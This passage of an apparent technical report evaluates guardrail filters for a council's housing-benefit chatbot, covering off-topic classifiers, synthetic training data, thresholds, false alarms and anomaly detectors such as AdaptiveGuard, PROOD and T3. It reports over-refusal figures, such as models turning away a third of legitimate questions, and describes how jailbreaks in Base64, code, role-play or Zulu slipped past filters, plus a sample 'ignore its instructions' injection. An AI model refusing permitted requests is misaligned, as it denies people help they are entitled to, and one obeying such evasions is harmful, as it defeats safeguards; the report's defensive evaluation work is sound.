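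The checks make it unlikely that the classifiers depend on one model's style, but language models may all tend to write the same obvious kinds of off-topic prompt. A model asked for one will readily write a request for a Python program, while a tenant is more likely to ask about her council tax. The labels are also uncertain, because a pair may be labelled off-topic only because GPT-4o was asked to make it so. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write off-topic prompts, about three in ten of the results were not off-topic.

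The agency has used the off-topic filter internally since September 2024, with thresholds typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Chua and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates from that use, so the published evidence doesn't include real traffic. A score of 0.5 also wouldn't mean an even chance that a message to the council is off-topic, because half of the training pairs were off-topic but only about 2% of the council's messages are. Chua and colleagues recommend labelling a sample of real queries after launch and retraining the filter on it.

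### What the tests on harmful prompts measured

Chua and colleagues also tested their classifiers on three collections of harmful prompts. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, 97% in TrustLLM and 86% in a set of locally specific harmful content. The cross-encoder, which had done better on the synthetic pairs, flagged 83%, 78% and 74%.

The researchers paired each harmful prompt with a random system prompt from their synthetic set. A request for bomb-making instructions is off-topic next to a system prompt about healthcare policy, as a request for a pasta recipe would be. The classifiers noticed the mismatch in most cases, but these figures don't show that they recognised harm, or whether they would flag a harmful request that fits the application, such as the tenant's question about hiding her partner.

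Their test on JailbreakBench is harder to interpret. JailbreakBench contains harmless prompts as well as attacks, and the bi-encoder separated the two with an AUROC of 0.92. The description suggests that the harmless prompts were also paired with random system prompts. If so, nearly all of them were off-topic too, and a classifier that judged only relevance should have scored about 0.5. It is unclear from the published account whether the bi-encoder learned something about the tone of attacks from the adversarial examples in its training data or the harmless prompts were paired with more suitable system prompts.

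### Near and far examples

Without specific instructions, a generator tends to write off-topic examples that are easy to reject. Asking for examples at several distances from the scope can help. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) uses four levels of distance. The table illustrates them with invented messages for the council.

| Level | Domain | Topic | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Related | "Can you work out my council tax reduction as well?" |
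| 2 | Same | Unrelated | "Who is in charge of the housing department?" |
| 3 | Different | Related | "Is it cheaper to buy a flat than to rent one?" |
| 4 | Different | Unrelated | "Give me a recipe for pasta with aubergines." |

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how much the distance between foreign examples and the normal data matters. They had Llama 3 70B write foreign examples and used them to train Llama 2 13B as a detector. To generate text close to the normal data, they put normal examples in the prompt. To generate distant text, they had the model write a few examples, then used those to prompt it for more.

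One set of tests used online comments as the normal data, which the detector also had to sort into toxic and harmless. Another used exchanges about unethical but non-violent behaviour. The table shows the share of foreign texts that the detector accepted when it accepted 95% of normal ones. For comparison, the last column shows the result of training on real examples from the foreign collection.

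| Normal data | Foreign data | Synthetic training | Real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 10% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Statements about minority groups | 13% | 5% |
| Unethical behaviour | Two other categories of harm | 56% | 22% |
| Unethical behaviour | Two further categories of harm | 66% | 51% |

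Synthetic examples worked as well as real ones for distant subjects but clearly worse for close ones. Detectors trained without any off-topic examples did much worse on most of these tests, and the best of them accepted 62% of film reviews. The council could therefore expect a classifier trained on synthetic examples to reject maths homework, but many questions about other benefits might still get through.

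Abbas and colleagues also had an advantage over the council, because they knew which kinds of off-topic text would appear in the test and prompted Llama 3 to write similar text. A detector trained on synthetic statements about minority groups and synthetic maths problems still accepted none of the programming problems, so some of the ability carried over to a kind of text absent from its training. All of the test data came from public collections and included no messages from an application's users.

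### Fence and a test on real queries

Lakara and colleagues tested their method, Fence, on real queries. Fence starts with a definition of the unwanted behaviour and harmless queries from the application's logs. For the prompt injection filter, the people responsible for the application supplied the definition. One language model, the generator, uses both to write unwanted queries, which it can invent or create by altering real queries.

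A second model, the discriminator, receives one real query and one synthetic query, and has to identify which is which and explain its choice. A third component, the optimizer, rewrites the generator's prompt to encourage the features that misled the discriminator and remove those that revealed the query as synthetic. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the optimizer finds little left to improve. The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, but the feedback is a written explanation and only the generator's prompt changes.

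The loop addresses a weakness in the training data. Because all the legitimate examples are real and all the unwanted ones are synthetic, a classifier could score perfectly in training just by recognising machine-written text. It would then let through a real off-topic query from a customer. When Lakara and colleagues let the discriminator's prompt change as well, it also drifted from its task and began to sort queries into safe and harmful, so they kept that prompt fixed.

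For the cash management chatbot, they trained Gemma-3-1B on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones. The test queries were all real and labelled by people. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and macro F1.

| Filter | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic caught, of 46 | Legitimate flagged, of 154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained on data from the full loop | 0.66 | 0.76 | about 22 | about 24 |
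| Gemma trained on data from a single pass | 0.45 | 0.73 | about 2 | about 11 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 0.45 | 0.72 | about 2 | about 12 |

The loop made a large difference, which fits the idea that the classifier learns the wrong cue from single-pass data. But even the best filter caught only about half of the off-topic queries and flagged about 16% of legitimate ones. At that rate the council would interrupt some 1,500 legitimate messages a day. The sample is small and comes from one chatbot, so results could be much better or worse in another application. Still, the gap between these results and an F1 of 0.99 on synthetic pairs is a good reason to distrust the synthetic score as a forecast.

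Fence did better at detecting prompt injection for the financial search engine. Its macro F1 was 0.92 on 467 legitimate queries and 114 attacks, compared with 0.86 for single-pass data and 0.73 for GPT-5.2. Attempts to make a search engine write code or follow new instructions may be easier to recognise than banking questions about the wrong product.

A large model might still be able to recognise off-topic queries, even though GPT-5.2 failed to. Another language model wrote GPT-5.2's prompt, and the published description mentions no examples of real queries, whereas Gemma learned from 250. If the bank's staff had unwritten rules about what belonged to the product, GPT-5.2 had no access to them.

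### Telling the model to refuse

The simplest alternative to a trained classifier is to tell the model in its system prompt to decline anything outside its job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow this instruction. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler, each with lists of permitted and forbidden requests. ChatGPT-5 wrote the in-scope questions, and three people checked them. The off-topic questions were multiple-choice exam questions. For a harder version, a Llama model rewrote each exam question to look like a request the assistant should handle, without changing the underlying question.

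| Model | In-scope answered | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 followed the instruction well, and newer ones may do better. Cheaper models did worse. GPT-4o mini would have turned away about a third of legitimate questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the exam questions, which it should have turned away. The figures for plain questions may overstate performance, because a multiple-choice physics question is easier to recognise as off-topic than a tenant's question about her passport. The tests also didn't use real traffic.

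Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to forget the text above and return to the system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of in-scope ones. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 (27B) answered 37% of in-scope questions, down from 74%, so a deployer can't assume that wording that helps one model will help another.

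Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, found the same sensitivity when a model only has to output a label. They tested 22 open models, which had to assign each question to law, finance or healthcare, or reject it as off-topic. Gemma 3 27B labelled 95% of valid questions correctly and rejected 97% of off-topic ones. WideMLP, a small trained network, scored 84% and 91%. Llama 3.2 3B rejected nearly everything and labelled only 18% of valid questions correctly. With Granite 4 Tiny, a differently formatted prompt raised accuracy on valid questions from 37% to 91% but lowered rejection of off-topic questions from almost 100% to 76%. These figures come from single runs on public datasets. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced the test, had found a smaller gap, with Llama 3.1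 8B and GPT-4o mini only just ahead of WideMLP.

### Cost and upkeep

Instructing the main model to refuse off-topic messages requires no extra component and adds almost no delay, but the model still has to process each one. Using a second language model to label messages adds another call for each message. A small classifier takes about 30 milliseconds and can keep off-topic messages from reaching the main model, but someone has to host it and produce its training data.

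When a model is instructed to refuse off-topic questions, one lapse can lead to more, because the same model reads the user's messages and has to follow the instruction. Lei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3, acting as a human resources assistant, a disguised question that it had previously answered. Immediately afterwards, it refused only 53% of plain off-topic questions, down from nearly 100%. A classifier that reads each message separately isn't affected by earlier lapses, but it may misclassify a reply such as "June" because it doesn't see the question being answered. It also outputs a probability that the deployer can act on, whereas an instructed model only answers or declines.

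Responsibility for upkeep also differs. The staff who write the council's system prompt can change or undo a refusal instruction in minutes, but they need to test it again whenever the supplier replaces the model, because the new model may respond differently to the same words. A Fence classifier stays the same until the council retrains it, but a change of scope requires a new definition, new synthetic queries and retraining by someone with the skills to do it. With Chua and colleagues' classifier, the council can edit the system prompt without retraining, provided that the classifier has learned to respond to such edits. The council can check this with a few dozen real questions about the new service.

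## Thresholds, false alarms and what happens to a flagged input

In its main test, the Government Technology Agency's bi-encoder caught 95% of off-topic prompts, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were off-topic. Roughly half of the test prompts were off-topic. On a council's chatbot where only 2% of messages are off-topic, the share of flags that are false alarms would therefore rise from one in a hundred to about one in three.

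### Why few flags are attacks

Precision depends on how common unwanted messages are. The detection rate and the false alarm rate don't, provided that the messages are of the same kinds. On balanced data, the false alarm rate F follows from the detection rate R and the precision P:

F = R × (1 − P) / P = 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0096

At that rate, the council's 9,790 legitimate messages produce about 94 false alarms a day. The filter also flags 190 of the 200 off-topic prompts and, if it catches attacks equally often, 9 or 10 of the 10 attacks. Attacks make up about 3% of the roughly 293 flags. Removing the false alarms would barely help staff find attacks, because off-topic prompts would still outnumber them by 20 to 1.

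Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the general argument for computer networks. If π is the base rate, the share of all events that are intrusions, then by Bayes' rule

P(intrusion | alarm) = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Axelsson's example is a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both and gives a false alarm on one event in 100,000, two out of three alarms are real. If it gives a false alarm on one event in 1,000, only 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate only reduces the share of real alarms from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. The anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed gave at least ten times as many as would be acceptable in his example.

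He found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but research on power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most would have lost all trust in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. 97% of the flags that the council's staff would see are not attacks.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A lower threshold catches more unwanted messages and stops more honest tenants, so the council has to put a price on each error. Suppose a false alarm costs £2, because some of the tenants it turns away will phone instead. The daily cost of a threshold is

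£2 × (false alarms) + (cost of a miss) × (unwanted messages missed)

The table works this out for three thresholds with invented error rates, to the nearest £10.

| Threshold | Unwanted caught | Legitimate flagged | Cost if a miss costs £1 | If £10 | If £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | £990 | £1,080 | £1,500 |
| Medium | 85% | 1% | £230 | £510 | £1,770 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | £100 | £860 | £4,220 |

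Each threshold is the cheapest for one of the three prices, but choosing a price is hard because misses don't all cost the same. Answering a recipe request might cost the council 10p, and a successful attack on a chatbot that can change records might cost £1,000. The average over 200 recipes and 10 attacks is about £48 a miss, which favours the low threshold. But the council would then interrupt 490 legitimate messages a day almost entirely because of the ten attacks, and the calculation assumes that the filter catches attacks as often as recipes. If it doesn't, a separate attack filter with its own threshold makes more sense. OpenAI similarly suggests a very low threshold for jailbreaks and more tolerance of misses where the worst outcome is bad advice about dog breeds.

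For a detector that outputs a probability p that a message is unwanted, the rule is simpler. Flagging is cheaper on average when

p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs £2 and a missed anomaly costs £10, the threshold is 1/6. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors cost the same, but Saha (2026) reports in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people use 0.5 by default without checking whether it suits their task.

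The probability also has to be right for the council's traffic. A classifier trained on equal numbers of legitimate and unwanted messages overstates the odds that a message is unwanted by a factor of about 47, the council's ratio of legitimate to unwanted messages. A live probability of 1/6 is odds of 0.2, which corresponds to classifier odds of about 9.3, or a score of 0.90. Singapore's agency, by comparison, typically sets its thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

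AUROC doesn't show which threshold to use, because it averages over all thresholds and leaves out the costs and the base rate. It can also be a poor guide to which detector to buy. For example, a detector that scores half of the unwanted messages above every legitimate one, and can't distinguish the other half from legitimate messages, has an AUROC of 0.75. So does a detector that scores half of the legitimate messages below every unwanted one and can't distinguish the rest from unwanted messages. When each threshold is set to catch half of the unwanted messages, the first detector raises no false alarms, while the second stops about 2,450 legitimate messages a day.

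Axelsson describes a useful check on any new setting, which is to compare it with choosing at random between two existing thresholds. Random choice can achieve any combination of detection rate and false alarm rate on the straight line between those of the two thresholds. For example, tossing a coin to choose between the low and medium thresholds in the table would catch 90% of unwanted messages and flag 3% of legitimate ones. A new version that also flags 3% of legitimate messages but catches only 88% of unwanted ones is worse than the coin toss.

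Some deployers fix the precision they need, then measure how many attacks they still catch. Abnormal's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* does this for email security, where a false alarm removes a legitimate email from someone's inbox. Abnormal, which sells email security, tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on difficult cases. At 99% precision, most caught only a small fraction of the attacks. The same models would have a different precision in a real inbox, because precision depends on the mix of attacks and safe mail.

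### Who gets the false alarms

A false alarm rate of 1% is harder to accept when the false alarms fall unevenly across users. Suppose 200 of the council's legitimate messages each day are in Polish and the filter flags a quarter of them, or 50. If it raises 94 false alarms a day in all, the other 44 are only about 0.5% of the remaining legitimate messages. A legitimate Polish message is then more than 50 times as likely to be flagged as one in another language.

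Such false alarms are also harder to avoid by rewording, because a tenant whose language or spelling set off the filter will probably set it off again. If false alarms were random and occurred at a rate of 1%, the chance of two in a row would be one in 10,000, and a tenant who reworded her question would almost certainly get through.

There is good reason to expect this pattern, since Alon and Kamfonas found misspelled and non-English prompts among the ordinary inputs with the highest perplexity. The size of the effect in deployed filters is much less clear, because false alarm rates are rarely reported by dialect or language. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues for evaluating guardrails separately for each context and language, with the same scrutiny as models.

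The council can do some of this itself by having staff label legitimate messages from each group. Small samples give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. If the filter passes all 100 legitimate Polish messages in a sample, the true rate for Polish messages could still be as high as 3%.

### What to do with a flagged message

Refusing is the usual response, and it suits a message clearly outside the scope, such as the recipe request. A good refusal tells the user what the chatbot can help with, as OpenAI's example does for cats and dogs. The council should add a phone number, because about a third of the people it refuses will have asked a legitimate question.

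For borderline scores, a chatbot can ask the user for clarification. For example, a narrowboat owner who asks about mooring fees can confirm in a few seconds that she means her housing benefit claim. Asking is less useful against an attacker because it gives them another try.

The application can also send flagged messages to a different model. A stronger model might recognise that a question in Tigrinya is about a new baby and a benefit claim. If the stronger model costs ten times as much per message, sending it all 293 flagged messages raises the council's model bill by about 26%. A more restricted model suits suspected attacks. It might answer only from the council's public web pages, with no access to anyone's claim, so a successful attacker would gain very little.

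Some messages need a person to read them, above all the one from the tenant in arrears who can't see the point of going on. But if staff spend three minutes on each flag, the 293 flags a day take nearly 15 hours of staff time, and her message could wait behind dozens of recipes. The council needs a second check that puts urgent messages first.

An anomaly score doesn't show why an input was flagged, so it isn't enough to decide how to handle that input. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) criticises detectors that only sort prompts into normal and abnormal, because an attack may need reporting to the security team, while junk text needs only an error message.

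A deployer can also log the flag and let the message through. This protects nobody at the time, but it is the right way to start with a new filter because staff can count the false alarms before any tenant suffers from them. It also lets the council wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to network alarms, arguing that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. In the council's case, a single flag raises the odds that a message is an attack rather than a legitimate question from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A second flag on the same user would raise them to about 10 to 1 if the flags were independent, but they often won't be, as with the Polish speaker whose every message sets off the filter.

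### Screening while the model writes

The time a deployer saves by running the filter alongside the model depends mainly on the filter's size. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured 0.01 seconds per prompt for a filter built on GPT-2 and 1.10 seconds for LlamaGuard-8B, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters.

Suppose the council's model takes three seconds to write a complete answer. The tenant waits 4.1 seconds if LlamaGuard-8B runs before the model, and three if both start together. Running them in parallel saves less time when the chatbot shows its answer word by word, because the application has to hold back the first words until the filter finishes. If those words are ready after half a second, the wait for them falls from 1.6 seconds to 1.1.

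If the council runs the filter and the model at the same time, it pays for answers it throws away. At 293 flags a day, these are at most 3% of its answers, and fewer if the filter usually finishes first, because OpenAI's example code then cancels the call to the model. If the filter takes only a hundredth of a second, the council may as well run it first, since running the two in parallel saves almost no time.

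### When the traffic changes

In April the council sends out its new form, and 1,500 legitimate messages a day are about it. If the filter flags 30% of these, it raises 450 false alarms a day, plus about 80 from the remaining messages, compared with a total of 94 before. The conformal bound on false alarms also no longer holds.

A jump from 293 flags a day to about 730 is easy to notice if staff track the daily total. Raising the threshold would be a poor remedy, since it would let more attacks through all year to fix a problem with one form. Because the council knows when the form goes out, staff can write likely questions about it in March and add them to the reference set. New groups of users are harder to plan for, and their false alarms may be too few to show up in the daily total.

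Retraining a filter on recent traffic to keep it current can make misuse look normal. One problem of anomaly detection that Axelsson lists is that an attacker may teach the system to treat his activities as normal. This can happen even if no attacker tries to do it. If the council replaced its reference set with 5,000 messages that the filter had recently passed, about five of them would be off-topic prompts that it had missed.

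Using only passed messages also leaves out legitimate ones that the filter flagged by mistake. If the filter flags a legitimate question about houseboats, that question never enters the new reference set, so the next version has even fewer examples of houseboats. The council therefore needs people to label a sample of both passed and flagged messages before it retrains the filter.

Retraining can change verdicts on messages that have nothing to do with the new data. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, describe how Cisco handles this. Cisco first runs a new version of a detector in the background on live traffic, where its verdicts have no effect. It then releases the new version to customers gradually and keeps the old one ready in case it has to revert. It also uses human labelling to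 detect when its automatic labels drift from people's judgement. Because this process is slow, Cisco's analysts respond to a spreading new attack by first writing a signature for it, which they check against stored prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate ones. They leave retraining until later.

### A filter that learns from attacks

AdaptiveGuard is designed to make retraining fast and automatic. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll road operator that had replaced a menu-based customer assistant with one built on a language model. The old assistant could only give prepared answers, but the new one might answer a driver who tells it to ignore its instructions and explain how to get past a toll point without paying.

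Existing safety filters did badly on attacks unlike their training data. Yang and colleagues tested LlamaGuard-8B on 100 harmful requests. It blocked 72% of them in plain language, 50% when they were split into pieces inside a role-play template, 20% when they were embedded in program code, and 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

AdaptiveGuard is a small GPT-2 model that classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe, and the application blocks the unsafe ones. It also checks for out-of-distribution prompts, which trigger an update to the classifier. At least in the published design, an unfamiliar attack that the classifier labels safe therefore still reaches the main model the first time.

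The researchers trained the classifier on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters, because Transurban's customers write short messages. They also used 17,176 jailbreaks to teach it to be unsure about unfamiliar text. For each prompt they computed an energy score from the classifier's raw outputs z₁ and z₂ for the two classes,

s(x) = −T × log( exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) )

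where T is a setting. With T at 1, outputs of 4 and 0 give −4.0, and less decisive outputs of 0.5 and 0 give −1.0. Training adds the penalty

(average of max(0, s(x) − m_in)² over ordinary prompts) + (average of max(0, m_out − s(x′))² over jailbreaks)

which pushes ordinary prompts below the limit m_in and jailbreaks above the limit m_out. If m_out were −1, a jailbreak with a score of −4 would add 9 to its average.

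After training, the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and keeps the smaller of the two. It flags the prompt if this distance is above the 99th percentile of the distances in the training data.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 harmful requests rewritten with ten kinds of attack, including role-play, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The headline figures are a detection rate of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%, although the paper elsewhere reports 992 requests caught, which is 94.5%. The precision implies that the detector also flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. A 99th-percentile threshold should flag about 1%, but the researchers set it on the training prompts, which tends to make it too strict. At 3.5%, the council would have about 340 false alarms a day. Long legitimate messages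 might be flagged even more often, since the classifier's training data included none.

For the learning test, the researchers gave the model the flagged attacks one at a time, updated it with LoRA after each, and measured how many of 50 other attacks of the same kind it blocked. AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance after a median of two updates, and LlamaGuard, updated the same way, after a median of four. Base64 and Zulu attacks took longest. An update took 0.6 seconds. Afterwards, the model still had an F1 score of about 85% on the 954 ordinary prompts, compared with 80% when the researchers updated all its weights instead.

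They also trained one model on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked every test prompt. They describe this as evidence that the model remembers earlier attacks, but they appear to have tested it on each attack just after training on that attack, so it isn't clear how well it would have blocked the first attack after training on the tenth.

The bigger difference between this test and a real application is the data the classifier learns from. All 992 prompts were attacks that the detector had flagged correctly. On the council's chatbot, the same detector might flag 340 legitimate questions, most of the 200 off-topic prompts and nine or ten attacks each day. If the classifier learned to treat every flagged message as unsafe, it would mostly learn to block tenants' messages. The tests also included no harmless Zulu prompts, so a classifier that learned to reject everything in Zulu would have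 scored perfectly on the Zulu attacks. A person would have to label the flagged messages before the classifier learned from them, which would make the process much slower.

### A filter that also reads the reply

Some prompts are ambiguous until the model starts to answer. Tint gives the example of a question about how to kill a child, which may come from a programmer who wants to stop a "child process" on a computer. PROOD therefore scores the prompt together with the beginning of the model's reply.

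The deployer first describes an unwanted category in a few words, such as "impossible to answer". Llama 3 then writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, working a randomly chosen common word into each for variety, and answers them all. PROOD embeds each prompt and each reply, joins the two embeddings, and fits one bell-shaped distribution to the unwanted pairs and another to the rest. The score for a new pair Z is

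Λ(Z) = log( p(Z | unwanted) / p(Z | other) )

PROOD keeps only the variance of each dimension and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the reply, because two hundred examples are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix. A version that estimated the full matrix had an F1 score of zero.

The detector recalculates the score after each token of the reply and stops as soon as the probability of the unwanted category rises above 99% or falls below 1%. If neither happens within 20 tokens, the prompt passes. The tokens already generated become the start of the user's answer, so checking a legitimate prompt wastes little computation.

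The 99% limit assumes that the two categories are equally common, so a prompt and reply reach it when they are 99 times as likely under the unwanted distribution as under the other. The council has one unwanted message for every 47 legitimate ones, so the true probability that a message at the limit is unwanted would be about 68%. For a category containing only the ten attacks, it would be 9%.

The table compares F1 scores on three public collections. The figures for OR-Bench are macro F1 over ten categories. COOD is an earlier detector that uses only the prompt.

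| Unwanted prompts | GPT-4 | COOD | PROOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need live data or other tools (TrustLLM) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Toxic requests, among harmless ones on similar subjects (OR-Bench) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Reading the reply probably accounts for much of the gain. Tint also tested a COOD-style score, apparently on prompts and replies together, and it reached 0.92 on AdvBench without PROOD's bell curves. Some of the signal may come from the model itself, because a reply that begins with a refusal strongly suggests that the request was harmful. That would still be useful to the council, because a reply warning the tenant about benefit fraud would differ from an ordinary answer even though her question about keeping her partner off her claim looks like an honest one.

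PROOD only recognises categories that somebody has described, so a kind of misuse that nobody thought of would have no category. The council could use "unrelated to housing benefit" as one category and "attempts to hide a change of circumstances" as another, and respond to each differently.

### Combining filters

Deployers often use several filters because each misses different things. Suppose the council has two, each of which catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of legitimate messages. The benefit of using both depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

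| The council flags a message if | Errors | Attacks caught | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter flags it | Independent | 99% | 195 |
| Either filter flags it | The same | 90% | 98 |
| Both filters flag it | Independent | 81% | 1 |
| Both filters flag it | The same | 90% | 98 |

If the misses are independent, the second filter misses a tenth of the 10% of attacks that got past the first, so 1% get past both. If both filters miss the same attacks, the second catches no additional ones. In the worst case, the two filters miss the same fluent attacks but raise false alarms on different tenants, and the council catches 90% of attacks with 196 false alarms. Five filters that each raise false alarms on 1% of legitimate messages, independently of one another, would stop about 480 legitimate messages a day.

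Requiring both filters to agree suits a drastic response, such as suspending an account. It also saves computation, because the second filter examines only what the first one flagged. The second filter would check 293 messages a day instead of 10,000, so the council could use a large model for it.

Two filters are more likely to fail on the same inputs when they work in the same way. OpenAI warns that a language model used as a filter has the same vulnerabilities as the model it protects, so one prompt injection might get past both, and recommends adding rules or more traditional classifiers. A perplexity filter and a classifier trained on fluent attacks are a sensible pair, because the classifier can catch fluent attacks that the perplexity filter misses. The council can check a pair by running both filters on the same labelled attacks and counting how many get past both. Multiplying the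 two published miss rates would give a reliable estimate only if the filters miss attacks independently, which is what the council is trying to find out.

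## Whether an unusual prompt is a dangerous one

An anomaly filter can stop an attack only if the attack looks unusual. The argument for expecting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks differ statistically from ordinary use.
2. A detector trained only on ordinary use measures that difference.
3. The detector will therefore stop attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.

*Trust The Typical* argues that adversarial prompts must depart from the usual patterns of natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. If that is right, a deployer can describe safe use once instead of continually collecting attacks.

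A weak version of the argument, that a filter stops dangerous prompts when they are off-topic, is plainly true for a narrow application. The council's filter stops a request for bomb-making instructions for the same reason it stops the pasta recipe, and it would also stop a harmless question about fireworks. The strong version is that harm itself makes a prompt unusual, so a detector can tell a dangerous request from a harmless one on the same subject. The council's filter can catch the tenant who wants to keep her partner off her claim only if the strong version is true.

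The first premise, that attacks look unusual, holds for the gibberish strings that GCG produces. It is doubtful for attacks in ordinary prose, since Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of 23 human-written jailbreaks. It is also doubtful when attackers know about the filter and write to get past it.

### How T3 scores a prompt

The detector in *Trust The Typical*, called T3, learned from about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions to AI assistants such as Alpaca and Dolly. T3 embeds every prompt with three different embedding models. In each embedding space, it draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. It draws a ball around each new prompt in the same way, using the other new prompts in the batch as neighbours, and then records four numbers.

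| Measure | Value for a new prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside the ball of any safe prompt, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of safe prompts' balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of safe prompts |
| Recall | The share of safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if any safe prompt lies inside that ball, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the council uses its 5,000 reference questions with k set to 5. If a new question lies inside the balls of five reference questions, its precision is 1 and its density is 5 / 25,000, or 0.0002. If the new question's own ball contains 25 reference questions, its recall is 25 / 5,000, or 0.005, and its coverage is 1.

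T3 uses the three embedding models to compute twelve numbers for each prompt. It learns which values are normal for safe prompts with either a Gaussian mixture model or a one-class support vector machine. It trains only on safe prompts, and 500 of them were enough for a high AUROC on most of the test collections.

### How T3 performed

The paper defines FPR@95 as an error rate on safe prompts, but its figures don't fit that definition. On AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts, the figures are 0.1577 and 0.1731, which match 82 and 90 out of 520 when rounded. On another test, with 600 toxic prompts and 1,500 safe ones, the figure of 0.2217 matches 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to it. The appendix also describes scores in which a high value means safe. The figures are therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it lets 95% of safe ones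 through, and the table below uses that interpretation.

| Harmful collection | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, one-class | Missed, mixture | Missed, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3% | 2% |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 16% | 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 54% | 45% |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 67% | 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 59% | 68% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 78% | 88% |
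| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 81% | 88% |

The paper's headline claim is up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models, but on this reading of the figures, the reduction is in missed harmful texts. The false alarm rate is 5% throughout, which for the council means about 490 legitimate messages flagged a day.

T3 did extremely well on OffensEval, a collection of offensive language from social media, and well on AdvBench, but it missed most of the harmful prompts in BeaverTails and XSTest. It also did not always beat safety classifiers. A 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard, scored by its probabilities, missed 36% of HarmBench.

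Simpler detectors did much worse, and some of their results contradict the first premise. With embeddings from one of T3's three models, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.25 on BeaverTails. By this measure, an AdvBench request looked more normal than a safe prompt in nearly three out of four pairs. This may be because AdvBench's requests are short, plain instructions, while the safe prompts include many odd ones.

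T3's results also depended heavily on the embeddings. One comparison with other detectors used larger embedding models, and T3 missed between 28% and 41% of OffensEval, up from 2% or 3%. It still beat the other detectors by a wide margin. But if T3 were detecting harm, a larger embedding model should not have made it so much worse.

### The help T3 gets from other prompts in the batch

Recall and coverage depend on which other new prompts T3 processes at the same time. On a benchmark, many of those prompts are harmful and come from one collection. The nearest neighbours of a harmful prompt are then other harmful prompts, so its ball is small and probably contains no safe prompts.

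When the researchers removed the recall and coverage measures, the share of harmful text that T3 missed on four collections rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The AUROC fell less, from at least 0.99 to 0.95–0.97. They interpret this as evidence that each measure detects a different kind of failure.

An attack on the council would usually arrive among ordinary messages, and there the two measures can't help. The reason comes from the paper's own proof of what recall should be for safe prompts. Take one new prompt, the n − 1 others in its batch, and one reference prompt. If the reference prompt and the others come from the same source, the reference prompt is equally likely to have any rank among the n distances to the new prompt. Its chance of being among the k nearest is therefore

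k / n

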